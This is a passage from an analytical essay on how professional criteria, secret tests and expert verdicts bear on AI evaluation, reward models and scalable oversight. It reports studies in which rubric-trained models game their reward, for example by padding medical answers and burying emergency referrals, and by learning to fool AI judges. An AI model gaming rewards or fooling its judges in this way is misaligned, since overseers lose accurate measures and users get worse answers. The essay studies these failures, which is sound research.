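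One thing that the two graders needed didn't exist at all. NCBE trains graders to rank papers against each other, so a 6 goes to the best papers in the pile even if none is complete. An essay that someone marks alone therefore has no official score. After the ranking, NCBE converts the written marks so that they have the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores in that jurisdiction. In its simplest form, the conversion is

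$$s = \mu_M + \sigma_M \times \frac{e - \mu_E}{\sigma_E}$$

Here $e$ is a candidate's written mark, $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and standard deviation of all candidates' written marks, and $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ are the same figures for the multiple-choice test. Suppose the multiple-choice scores average 140 out of 200 with a standard deviation of 15, and the written marks average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A written mark of 4.2 then becomes 155. If more lenient graders had given the same candidates an average of 4.2, a mark of 4.2 would become 140. The totals that Katz and colleagues report instead match a simple proportion, in which 4.2 out of 6 (70%) becomes 140 out of 200 regardless of other candidates' marks. The official method could have given GPT-4 a higher or a lower score.

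The claim that GPT-4 passed doesn't depend much on this. Its total was 297, and 270 is enough to pass in most states that use the exam. The written score could have dropped from 140 to 113, which is an average mark of about 3.4, without changing the result.

The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% was much weaker. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, put GPT-4 near the 68th percentile instead of the 90th, a conclusion that the original researchers rejected. The examiners publish no percentiles for this exam. The higher figure matches a chart from a February exam in Illinois, and most people who sit in February have already failed in July and tend to score lower. A July chart gives the 68th percentile. GPT-4 falls at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and slightly below the middle among those who passed. On the written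 part alone, the estimates for the same two groups are about the 42nd and the 15th percentile. These written estimates depend on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve and on the doubtful mark of 4.2.

GPT-4's score was practically the same in all these comparisons, and only the group of people it was compared with changed. The missing evidence was a table of candidates' scores, which the examiners withheld even though they have the data to produce one. Withholding it distorted the headline more than any secrecy about how to grade an essay.

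The graders were competent, but whether an evaluation can be trusted also depends on the evaluators' interests. Casetext, a legal AI company that collaborated on the study, had just launched an assistant that ran on GPT-4, and OpenAI did the check for exam questions in its own model's training data. Katz and colleagues did publish GPT-4's written answers and marks and invited readers to reach their own conclusions, so someone with the official materials can grade the essays again.

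### When a secret test is the better check

A serious argument for secrecy is that people and models can prepare for a test they have seen. Suppose a good contract must meet 20 equally weighted requirements, and lawyers publish ten of them. A developer trains a model until it meets all ten, and it also meets five of the unpublished ones. It scores 100% on the published requirements and 50% on the unpublished ones, so it meets 75% overall. The gap shows that the model learned the published list better than it learned to draft contracts. If the lawyers publish the other ten and the developer trains on them too, the next model may score 100% on everything. Nobody can then tell whether it would meet a twenty-first requirement that was never written down.

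The bar examiners rely on secrecy. They mix unscored trial questions into the multiple-choice test without telling candidates which ones they are. To catch graders whose standards drift as they get tired, Olson recommends putting papers from the practice round back into the pile with their agreed scores hidden, since a grader who could see the old score might repeat it. *PRBench* keeps some of its professional tasks private for a similar reason. Such secrecy has failed in auditing, where auditors obtained leaked lists of the audits their regulator planned to inspect.

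In each of these examples, the person running the test has the answers, and the person or model under test doesn't. Withholding criteria from the party being judged can therefore help oversight, but it does harm when the overseer can't see them either. A regulator can't tell whether a hidden rubric omits the fraud exception or rewards a habit. The check for leaked questions in the GPT-4 study had this problem, because OpenAI, whose model was being tested, had the training data and everyone else had to trust its report.

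An AI developer is often both the party being tested and the overseer. It trains the model, so it has a reason to want a high score, but it also decides whether the model is safe to release. If a profession withholds its criteria, the developer can't use them to game the test, but it can't use them to oversee the model either. An independent body could hold the criteria, run the test and report only a score. It would have to limit the number of attempts, because otherwise a developer could work out the criteria from the scores by resubmitting a contract with one clause changed each time.

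A bare score also leaves the developer without guidance on what to fix, and gives anyone who suspects a mistake little to go on. The rules of the State Bar of Nevada (2024) let candidates buy copies of their essays, but without the graders' marks or comments, and allow no appeal against the result. Nevada's graders may be no less careful than graders elsewhere, but candidates can't tell from these copies how carefully their essays were graded.

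NCBE limits these problems by keeping its essay questions secret only temporarily. Candidates don't see the questions before the exam, but about three months after the July 2022 exam, anyone could buy them with the grading materials. Someone who doubted the standard could then examine it, and the release didn't compromise the next exam, which would use new questions. An AI test could work the same way if its holder had a steady supply of new tasks and criteria. According to Gundersen, NCBE takes at least two years to prepare essay questions and their grading materials, and volunteer lawyers do much of the work.

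## What a reward model learns when criteria are missing

A developer who can't get a profession's criteria may still be able to buy its verdicts. A reward model trained on those verdicts will learn something about good work. But if the reward model misses what matters most, a second model trained to score well on it can produce worse work while its score goes up.

### What verdicts reveal on their own

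Suppose a lawyer's opinion of a liability clause is a weighted sum of its features. Clause $A$ then has the score $r_A = \sum_k w_k x_{A,k}$. Here $x_{A,k}$ is 1 if the clause has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is how much that feature matters to the lawyer. The Bradley–Terry formula for the probability $P(A \succ B)$ that she prefers clause $A$ to clause $B$ then rearranges to

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})$$

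A developer can estimate the left side by showing similar pairs to many lawyers. If the developer also knows which features to look for, they can estimate the weights from the lawyers' choices. For example, if lawyers choose a clause with a fraud exception over an otherwise identical one without it 88% of the time, the exception has a weight of about 2.

According to *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), this works only if the differences between the compared answers span all the attributes. Suppose every clause in the data has exceptions for both fraud and confidentiality, or for neither. A preference of 88% then shows that the two weights add up to 2, but they could be 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, and more verdicts on such pairs won't show which. If no clause has a fraud exception, the verdicts contain no information about its weight. Verdicts also determine only the ratios between weights, because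 a lawyer who cares half as much about everything but chooses with half as much randomness would make the same choices.

When the developer receives only verdicts, without the criteria behind them, the developer doesn't know the features either, and the reward model has to learn them from the text. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive an upper limit on the resulting error. The limit depends on how far apart the true scores are and on what they call connectivity, or how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter when the reward model is in use. If a feature varies in use but never in the comparisons, connectivity can fall to zero, and the limit then guarantees nothing.

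They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions. The model whose training data matched the test ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% and 74.8% for the models trained on two safety-focused datasets. The "correct" rankings came from another reward model, so the test measures agreement with that model. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can buy verdicts only on routine contracts shouldn't expect a good reward model for unusual ones.

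Real choices may not follow any single score, in which case training finds the score that fits them most closely. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this score can reverse the ranking evaluators would give after careful thought. Lawyers who skim two long contracts may pick the one in the more familiar format. A reward model can represent that preference, but no one can tell from the lawyers' choices alone whether they valued the format or hadn't read the rest.

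The best evidence that bare verdicts carry professional judgment comes from *JudgmentBench*, in which attorneys ranked legal answers much better by comparing them than by filling in rubrics. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues checked how much of the attorneys' success in comparisons came from length. They had the weaker answers rewritten to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and brought attorneys back for 300 more comparisons. If extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the attorneys' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. This needn't be a bias, because careful legal analysis often takes more words. But a reward model trained on such comparisons could do fairly well by measuring length, and a model trained against it would learn to pad its answers.

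The attorneys' rubrics had a different problem. Their written criteria mostly didn't capture what made one answer better than another. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

A developer can also try to work backwards from verdicts to criteria. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes principles to explain a sample of choices, then tests whether applying them reproduces those choices. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports competitive results from only 70 pairs. Lawyers can read and correct a principle, which they can't do with a hidden score. The language model might propose the fraud exception from its general knowledge, but comparisons in which the exception never varies can't confirm it.

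### What a list of criteria adds

With a rubric, the developer doesn't need to infer the criteria from choices. The general form of the rubric reward also allows for faults, which have negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The term $g_k$ is 1 if the judging model finds that the criterion's description fits the answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer therefore earns credit for each desirable feature it has and each fault it avoids. A fraud exception counts under this formula even if nobody has compared a clause that has one with a clause that doesn't.

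| The developer has | What it can recover | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Which answers experts tend to prefer, among answers like those compared | The reasons, and the weight of any feature that never varied |
| Verdicts and a list of criteria | The relative weights of the listed criteria, if the pairs vary them all separately | What the unlisted criteria are, though unexplained verdicts can reveal that some exist |
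| Criteria and weights, without verdicts | A score for any answer, including kinds that nobody has compared | Any criterion that isn't on the list |

Having both rubric scores and lawyers' judgments is more useful than one would expect from the formulas. If lawyers keep rejecting clauses that score 1.0 on the rubric, the developer knows the rubric is missing something, even if the lawyers won't say what it is.

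The weighted sum in effect gives a weight of zero to any criterion that nobody listed. It also lets a draft offset a missed essential criterion by meeting enough optional ones. With weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, a draft that omits the fraud exception loses 1.0 but can gain 1.2 by meeting four optional criteria.

### The theory of omitted criteria

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens when an objective leaves out things people value. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only $J$ of the attributes,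 where $J < L$, and the machine improves this proxy as far as possible.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

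An example shows what is lost when a criterion is missing. Suppose a model has 9 units of effort to divide between three qualities of a contract, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The contract's true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{c}$, so each extra unit of a quality adds less than the one before. Lawyers know about all three qualities but withhold $c$, so the developer measures only $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$.

| | Effort on a, b, c | Measured score | True value |
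|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria known | 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| Criterion c withheld | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Withholding $c$ raises the measured score by 0.78 and lowers the true value by 0.96, so a developer who saw only the measured score would choose the worse contract. Training on an incomplete objective can still be better than no training. A model that began with 1 unit of each quality would have a true value of 3, and training on the incomplete objective would raise it to 4.24.

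The second theorem concerns much larger losses. It applies when any change to the world, if pushed far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable. Full optimisation of the proxy then drives utility below any given level if an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Suppose that $c$ can fall to −41, and that each unit below zero frees a unit of effort but reduces the true value by 1. The contract might, for instance, remove protections that the client already had. The model can then put 25 units into each of $a$ and $b$, which raises the measured score to 10 but lowers the true value to 10 − 41 = −31.

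Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens for every other pair of attributes they could have rewarded. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that economists study a similar problem in contracts with employees, whose pay depends on what an employer can measure.

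These results depend on assumptions that professional work may not meet. A fraud exception takes up only a dozen words, which leaves room to state the cap clearly, so a model gains little by dropping it. Some qualities also improve together, as when research that finds the right statute turns up the relevant exception too. The theorems assume that the machine optimises a fixed proxy completely, but a developer can stop early, while true value is still rising. The loss is also harmless if the lowest level an omitted quality can fall to is harmless.

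Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. In one, the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the other, the person keeps revising the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time, and the machine acts slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the contract example, the person would add $c$ as soon as it began to run low.

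Both remedies are harder to use when a profession withholds the criterion. In the model, the person knows everything she values but can't write it all down. A developer may not know that $c$ exists, so it can neither hold $c$ constant nor add it to the proxy. Verdicts help because a lawyer who compares the two finished contracts will prefer the one worth 5.20 to the one worth 4.24. The developer then knows to stop, but not what to fix.

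### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment close to this theory. The research team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with rubrics, using a weighted sum of rubric scores as the reward. They then scored its answers in two ways. Rubric coverage is the share of credit earned on the detailed criteria written for each case in OpenAI's HealthBench, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and the team had kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

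After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers also became about four times as long. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text. In a second training run with regular checks, most of the decline in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps, so stopping a little early wouldn't have prevented it.

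Language models did all the judging. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the main scores, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other. The decline was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. Scores fell with all three judges, so the direction of the change is more credible than its exact size.

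The team blames the way the reward adds up criteria. Each criterion adds a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet, so a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost credit by meeting easy criteria. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, within the roughly one-point change that paraphrasing alone caused.

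They then kept the same criteria but changed how these were combined into a score. When the model earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, it ended at 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped (27.1), and neither did tripling the weight of the critical criteria while cutting that of trivial ones (25.3).

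In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar reversal, which they attributed to what the rubrics leave out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a fairly accurate model as the judge. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

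Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it can mislead, ramble or overstate. They describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't retrain the model with the missing penalties added.

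*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close to providing that test. The team added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness ended at 34.2, about the same as when the team grouped the original criteria. The team doesn't count the new criterion as part of its method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. That resemblance makes it a good stand-in for a criterion that a profession had withheld and then disclosed. Combined with the team's full grouping method, it brought appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model. Each explanation therefore seems to account for only part of the loss.

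If the problem is omitted criteria, a profession that won't say what counts as a fault can do real damage, and developers should pay for lists of faults first. If the problem is how the criteria are added up, a developer can repair some of the damage without the profession's help, since a language model grouped the criteria in this experiment. But professional knowledge also includes which requirements must be met together. A medical association could publish every item on a checklist and still withhold which ones a doctor must never trade against the others.

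A judge can also misapply the criteria it has, which neither explanation covers. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judging model, the share of newly earned medical credit that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weaker judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a related idea in place of the right one. In a similar experiment, *MetaRubric* (2026) found judges giving credit for information that was missing from the answer. Disclosing the criteria wouldn't fix this, because the judge already had them.

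*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. This can discourage gaming, but it draws only on criteria that the developer already has.

The same training had mixed effects in other domains. On a broader measure than the physicians' criteria, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in creative and practical writing. The team doesn't know why writing improved. In medicine, appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the team instead trained the model to imitate sample answers, each chosen by rubric score as the best of six. Choosing among six answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of training steps do, which may explain the difference.

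The physicians' criteria in these experiments were public, but the team chose not to train on them. The criteria were still important for detecting the failure, because the usual coverage score showed only progress. Judges without a rubric also detected it. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94% of the time. A developer without the criteria could therefore have noticed the problem from the judges' preferences alone, provided the judges were competent.

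### Legal criteria, and the gap in accounting

The legal project *LexReward* shows what criteria can add when experts supply them. It has rubrics for style, legal content and reasoning. The content rubric, which Cai and colleagues call "element", covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A language model scores each of these four from 0 to 1, and the reward is their average. The reasoning rubric covers whether the steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition.

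To test the element rubric, they used it to pick the best of five models' answers to questions about statutes, criminal charges, sentences, case analysis and financial calculations. The chosen answers scored 60.3 on average, compared with 49.6 for all five models' answers. When they reduced the rubric to a single criterion, checking only the people involved did no better than picking at random (49.6), while checking only the statutes scored 60.0, almost as high as the full rubric. On this test, a profession could therefore do little harm by withholding the rubric's other three criteria, but a good deal more by withholding the one about statutes.

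The reward models that Cai and colleagues trained on these rubrics did better than the rubrics. The model for the element criteria picked answers that scored 66.3, but Skywork-Qwen, a general-purpose reward model trained on far more data and without this legal scheme, picked answers that scored 68.0. On legal reasoning, Skywork-Qwen came within 0.3 points of the specialised model. This is evidence against the premise that oversight needs a profession's own criteria, at least for questions whose answers are in statutes and court records.

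The criteria were more useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from sample answers scored 60.6 on the same legal questions. Rewarding it only for a correct final answer, such as the right charge, raised this to 60.9, while the element reward model raised it to 66.7. On legal reasoning, the element reward model raised the score only from 56.0 to 56.4, while the final-answer reward lowered it to 55.3. Even in law, where courts publish outcomes, known outcomes were a poor substitute for criteria in these tests.

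These tests all use Chinese court cases, which have published judgments to learn from and known answers to check against. None of them involves criteria that lawyers keep to themselves. Commercial contracts have no such judgments or answers, so the results are weak evidence of whether a reward model would detect that a supplier's draft lacks a fraud exception.

The experiments also leave out accounting. Mahmoud and colleagues mention rubric benchmarks for finance, and the finance tasks in *PRBench* are close to accounting, but explaining a liquidity ratio is different from auditing a company. A rubric based on published accounts could check that the notes disclose a lawsuit or explain how the company values its inventory, but not whether the auditor counted the inventory or followed up a suspicious invoice, because that evidence is in the audit file. As in the medical rubrics, nearly all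 its weight would be on what a report should contain, and a model trained on it might well learn to write complete and reassuring reports about accounts that are wrong.

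## Oversight methods that do without the experts' criteria

A developer who can't get a profession's criteria can still try to supervise an AI system with laypeople, weaker models or other AI systems. The main methods all save experts' time, but each still depends on ground truth from experts at some step.

| Method | What stands in for the expert | Where it still needs expert truth |
|---|---|---|
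| Sandwiching | Laypeople who question the model | The final check of their work |
| Debate | A judge who hears two AI systems argue | Known answers that show whether judges decide correctly |
| AI-written critiques | A model that looks for faults | Cases that show whether the critic knows more than the judge |
| Weak labels | Verdicts from a less capable person or model | The test of whether the trained model has outgrown its teacher |

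### Laypeople, with an expert at the end

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to sandwiching in law and medicine, two of the fields at issue here. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The model answered three of the four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

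Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They caught more of its mistakes, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not reliably better than the other group's 69%. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants beat both the model and their own unaided scores. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy beats the model only while laypeople know things that the model doesn't. Models better than the now outdated GPT-3.5 make the task harder,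 because laypeople have to find rarer mistakes to do better than they would by accepting every answer.

A more recent experiment avoided the need for a final expert by fixing the right answer in advance. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* took 37 specifications based on real websites and treated each as a user's hidden requirements. A simulated user without expertise answered simple multiple-choice or ranking questions, and a language model then counted how many of the requirements the resulting document met. With GPT-5, documents met 67% of them, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. This design can test whether an AI system has understood a client, but not whether a contract protects the client, because the client's wishes may also omit the fraud exception.

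For that, somebody competent has to check the result. Suppose a share $q$ of the clauses that laypeople produce with a model's help is sound. The experts approve sound clauses with probability $s$ and unsound ones with probability $f$. The share they approve is

$$a = s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

If experts approve sound clauses at rate $s$ and unsound ones at rate $f$, whichever method produced them, then two methods that produce sound clauses at rates $q_1$ and $q_2$ will differ in measured approval by $(s-f)(q_1-q_2)$. Experts who ignore the missing exception may approve unsound clauses as readily as sound ones, in which case $s$ equals $f$ and every method gets the same score. Experts who reject half of all sound clauses and every unsound one out of general hostility do less harm. Methods with true rates of 90% and 70% would score 45% and 35%, which is too low but in the right order.

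Bias is worse when the experts apply it only to the laypeople's clauses. Suppose 90% of clauses are sound under expert supervision and 88% under lay supervision, so the lay method is nearly good enough to replace the experts. If the experts know who supervised each clause and reject a quarter of the laypeople's sound ones, the lay score drops to 66% and the method looks like a failure. Hiding the source of each clause prevents this, unless the style reveals it. A developer can also plant faults in good clauses to see whether the experts object, but it can plant only the faults it knows about. If the experts refuse to take part, the developer can rely only on the laypeople's own confidence, which rose for wrong answers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues.

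### Two AI systems argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can attack it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 judgments by people who weren't experts in the subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each question had two options, and debate raised accuracy from 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 57.6%, which is somewhat better. When a single AI system argued for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups of judges reached 65.3% when their votes were weighted.

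AI judges benefited less consistently from reading debates. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline could be due to chance. A developer that replaces human judges with models to save money may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

Earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review are more relevant to withheld knowledge. Debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, because they could show the judge the relevant passages. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. So a lay judge can learn a professional rule from AI debaters that know it, without the profession's help. But the debaters can't bring up a rule or a client's file that the profession has also kept from the AI systems.

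Even a debater that can state the rule correctly may not be able to prove it. One debater can point out that the liability clause has no fraud exception, and a layperson can check that by reading the clause. The other can reply that the exception is unnecessary in this country. The layperson can settle the matter only if a debater can cite a statute or a court decision.

The mathematical work on debate also gives experts a role. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the proofs treat a task as a computation that occasionally relies on a person's judgment, which defines what is correct. The protocols need only a few such judgments to catch a false claim. That would greatly reduce a profession's bargaining power, since a developer would need a few honest experts instead of thousands. But if those few answer dishonestly, the proofs don't guarantee that the result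 is true.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate made models less prone to exploit an AI judge's mistakes when they learned mathematics. Accuracy still levelled off below what training on known answers could achieve. The paper also warns that models trained this way will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, and that results may differ on tasks without a clear right answer.

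### A single critique

Much of the benefit of debate may come from one independent objection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer alone. In another, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic improved judging by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 with the main instructions, and judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. Letting the two sides respond to each other added almost nothing to the benefit of the critic's opening statement.

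The method worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of taking the critic's word. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They could test the first condition because programs have tests and puzzles have solutions. Running the same check on a contract critic would require a set of clauses that competent lawyers have already judged.

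An AI critic's objections may be wrong. Research from 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and computer code, but also described problems that didn't exist. A programmer can run the code to see whether an objection is right, but someone who isn't a lawyer may strike a harmless sentence from a legal document because the objection sounded confident.

### A strong model learns from weak labels

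In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the result: a model at GPT-4's level, taught only by one at GPT-2's level, recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. Researchers measure the recovered share as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

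The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose paralegals' verdicts on contracts are 70% accurate, a model trained on them reaches 82%, and the same model trained on correct verdicts would reach 90%. Training on the paralegals' verdicts has then recovered 12 of the 20 points between the paralegals' accuracy and the ceiling, or 60%. That training required no lawyers, but every number in the calculation depends on knowing the correct verdicts.

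A student can outdo its teacher because it already has a good deal of relevant knowledge, and because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. But it can learn consistent mistakes. If the paralegals all believe that caps never need a fraud exception, the student can learn that rule as easily as a correct one. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students still trail models trained on correct labels, and confidently wrong labels do much more damage when new cases differ from the labelled ones. A developer can't always make up for poor labels by buying more, since the research cited in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that too many of them eventually wiped out the gain.

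Experts' incomplete answers can also be useful. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from labels that only rule an answer out. For example, a specialist may know that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model's mistakes will then match the excluded diagnosis a third of the time. If the model chooses the excluded diagnosis in 10% of cases, it is wrong in about 30% and right in about 70%. This estimate depends on the specialists choosing honestly. If they avoid ruling out the wrong diagnoses the model gives most often, the model will seem more accurate than it is.

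### Rubrics that models write

A developer could also ask a language model what a good answer requires. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better answer. They selected difficult pairs, including some in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one rubric. Judging models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human rubric.

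| Judging model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The seven models tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, and the gain was about 27 points for most of them. Generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. The automatic methods recovered at most 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. A developer who trains on such rubrics risks the failure described earlier, in which the score rises while the answers get worse.

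One task was to calculate how much $120,000 would grow to in 30 years, but it gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that requested the rate.

That criterion wasn't secret, and most people would think of it. The test covers chat, coding, science, following instructions and safety, with no separate section for law, medicine or accounting. It therefore measures how often models overlook requirements that were available to them, a problem that better models may fix, rather than the harm from a rule that a profession has withheld. Choosing difficult pairs probably also makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary work.

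Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written medical rubrics worked as well in training as human-written ones. This seems to conflict with the results above, but their model wrote its rubrics from reference answers, so it already had someone's idea of a good answer.

Once a rubric exists, applying it is less of a problem. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B used physicians' agreed criteria to judge medical answers. It agreed with individual physicians' verdicts at a macro-F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 between physicians.

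### Model rubrics for 823 patient encounters

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, compared the two kinds of rubric in medicine. They tested Hyperscribe, an AI system that turns a recorded consultation into notes in the patient's chart. For each of 823 cases, 736 of them real, two clinicians chose the best and worst of several AI-written notes and each wrote a rubric. The team accepted a clinician's rubric only if the best note outscored the worst in all three scoring runs. OpenAI's o3 wrote a third rubric for each case, which didn't have to pass this test.

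A scoring model then used all three rubrics to rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The team compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of notes the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rankings agree on 71% of pairs.

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at 0.47 to 0.57, but with the model's rubrics at only 0.34 to 0.44. For the last three, agreement was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 with the model. The model's rubrics now agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, and they cost two cents each, compared with about $29.50 for a clinician's.

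About two-thirds of this change came from lower agreement between the clinicians' rubrics. On a simple average across versions, agreement between clinicians fell by about 0.12, while agreement with the model rose by about 0.06. The notes had improved, with median scores up from 84% to about 95%, and good notes are harder to rank. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest of the change to improvement in the model's rubrics. However, o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the same rubrics were apparently used to rank different notes, and the rise may be due more to the later notes than to the rubrics.

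The task also suited a model, because the rubrics judged whether a note recorded what was said, not whether the treatment was right, and the model had the transcript. Every rubric had to include a criterion for completeness and one against repetition, which would bring any two rankings closer together. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study and employed several of its authors. The result is good evidence that models can write criteria when they have the text to check an answer against, but weak evidence that they can write them for a diagnosis or an audit.

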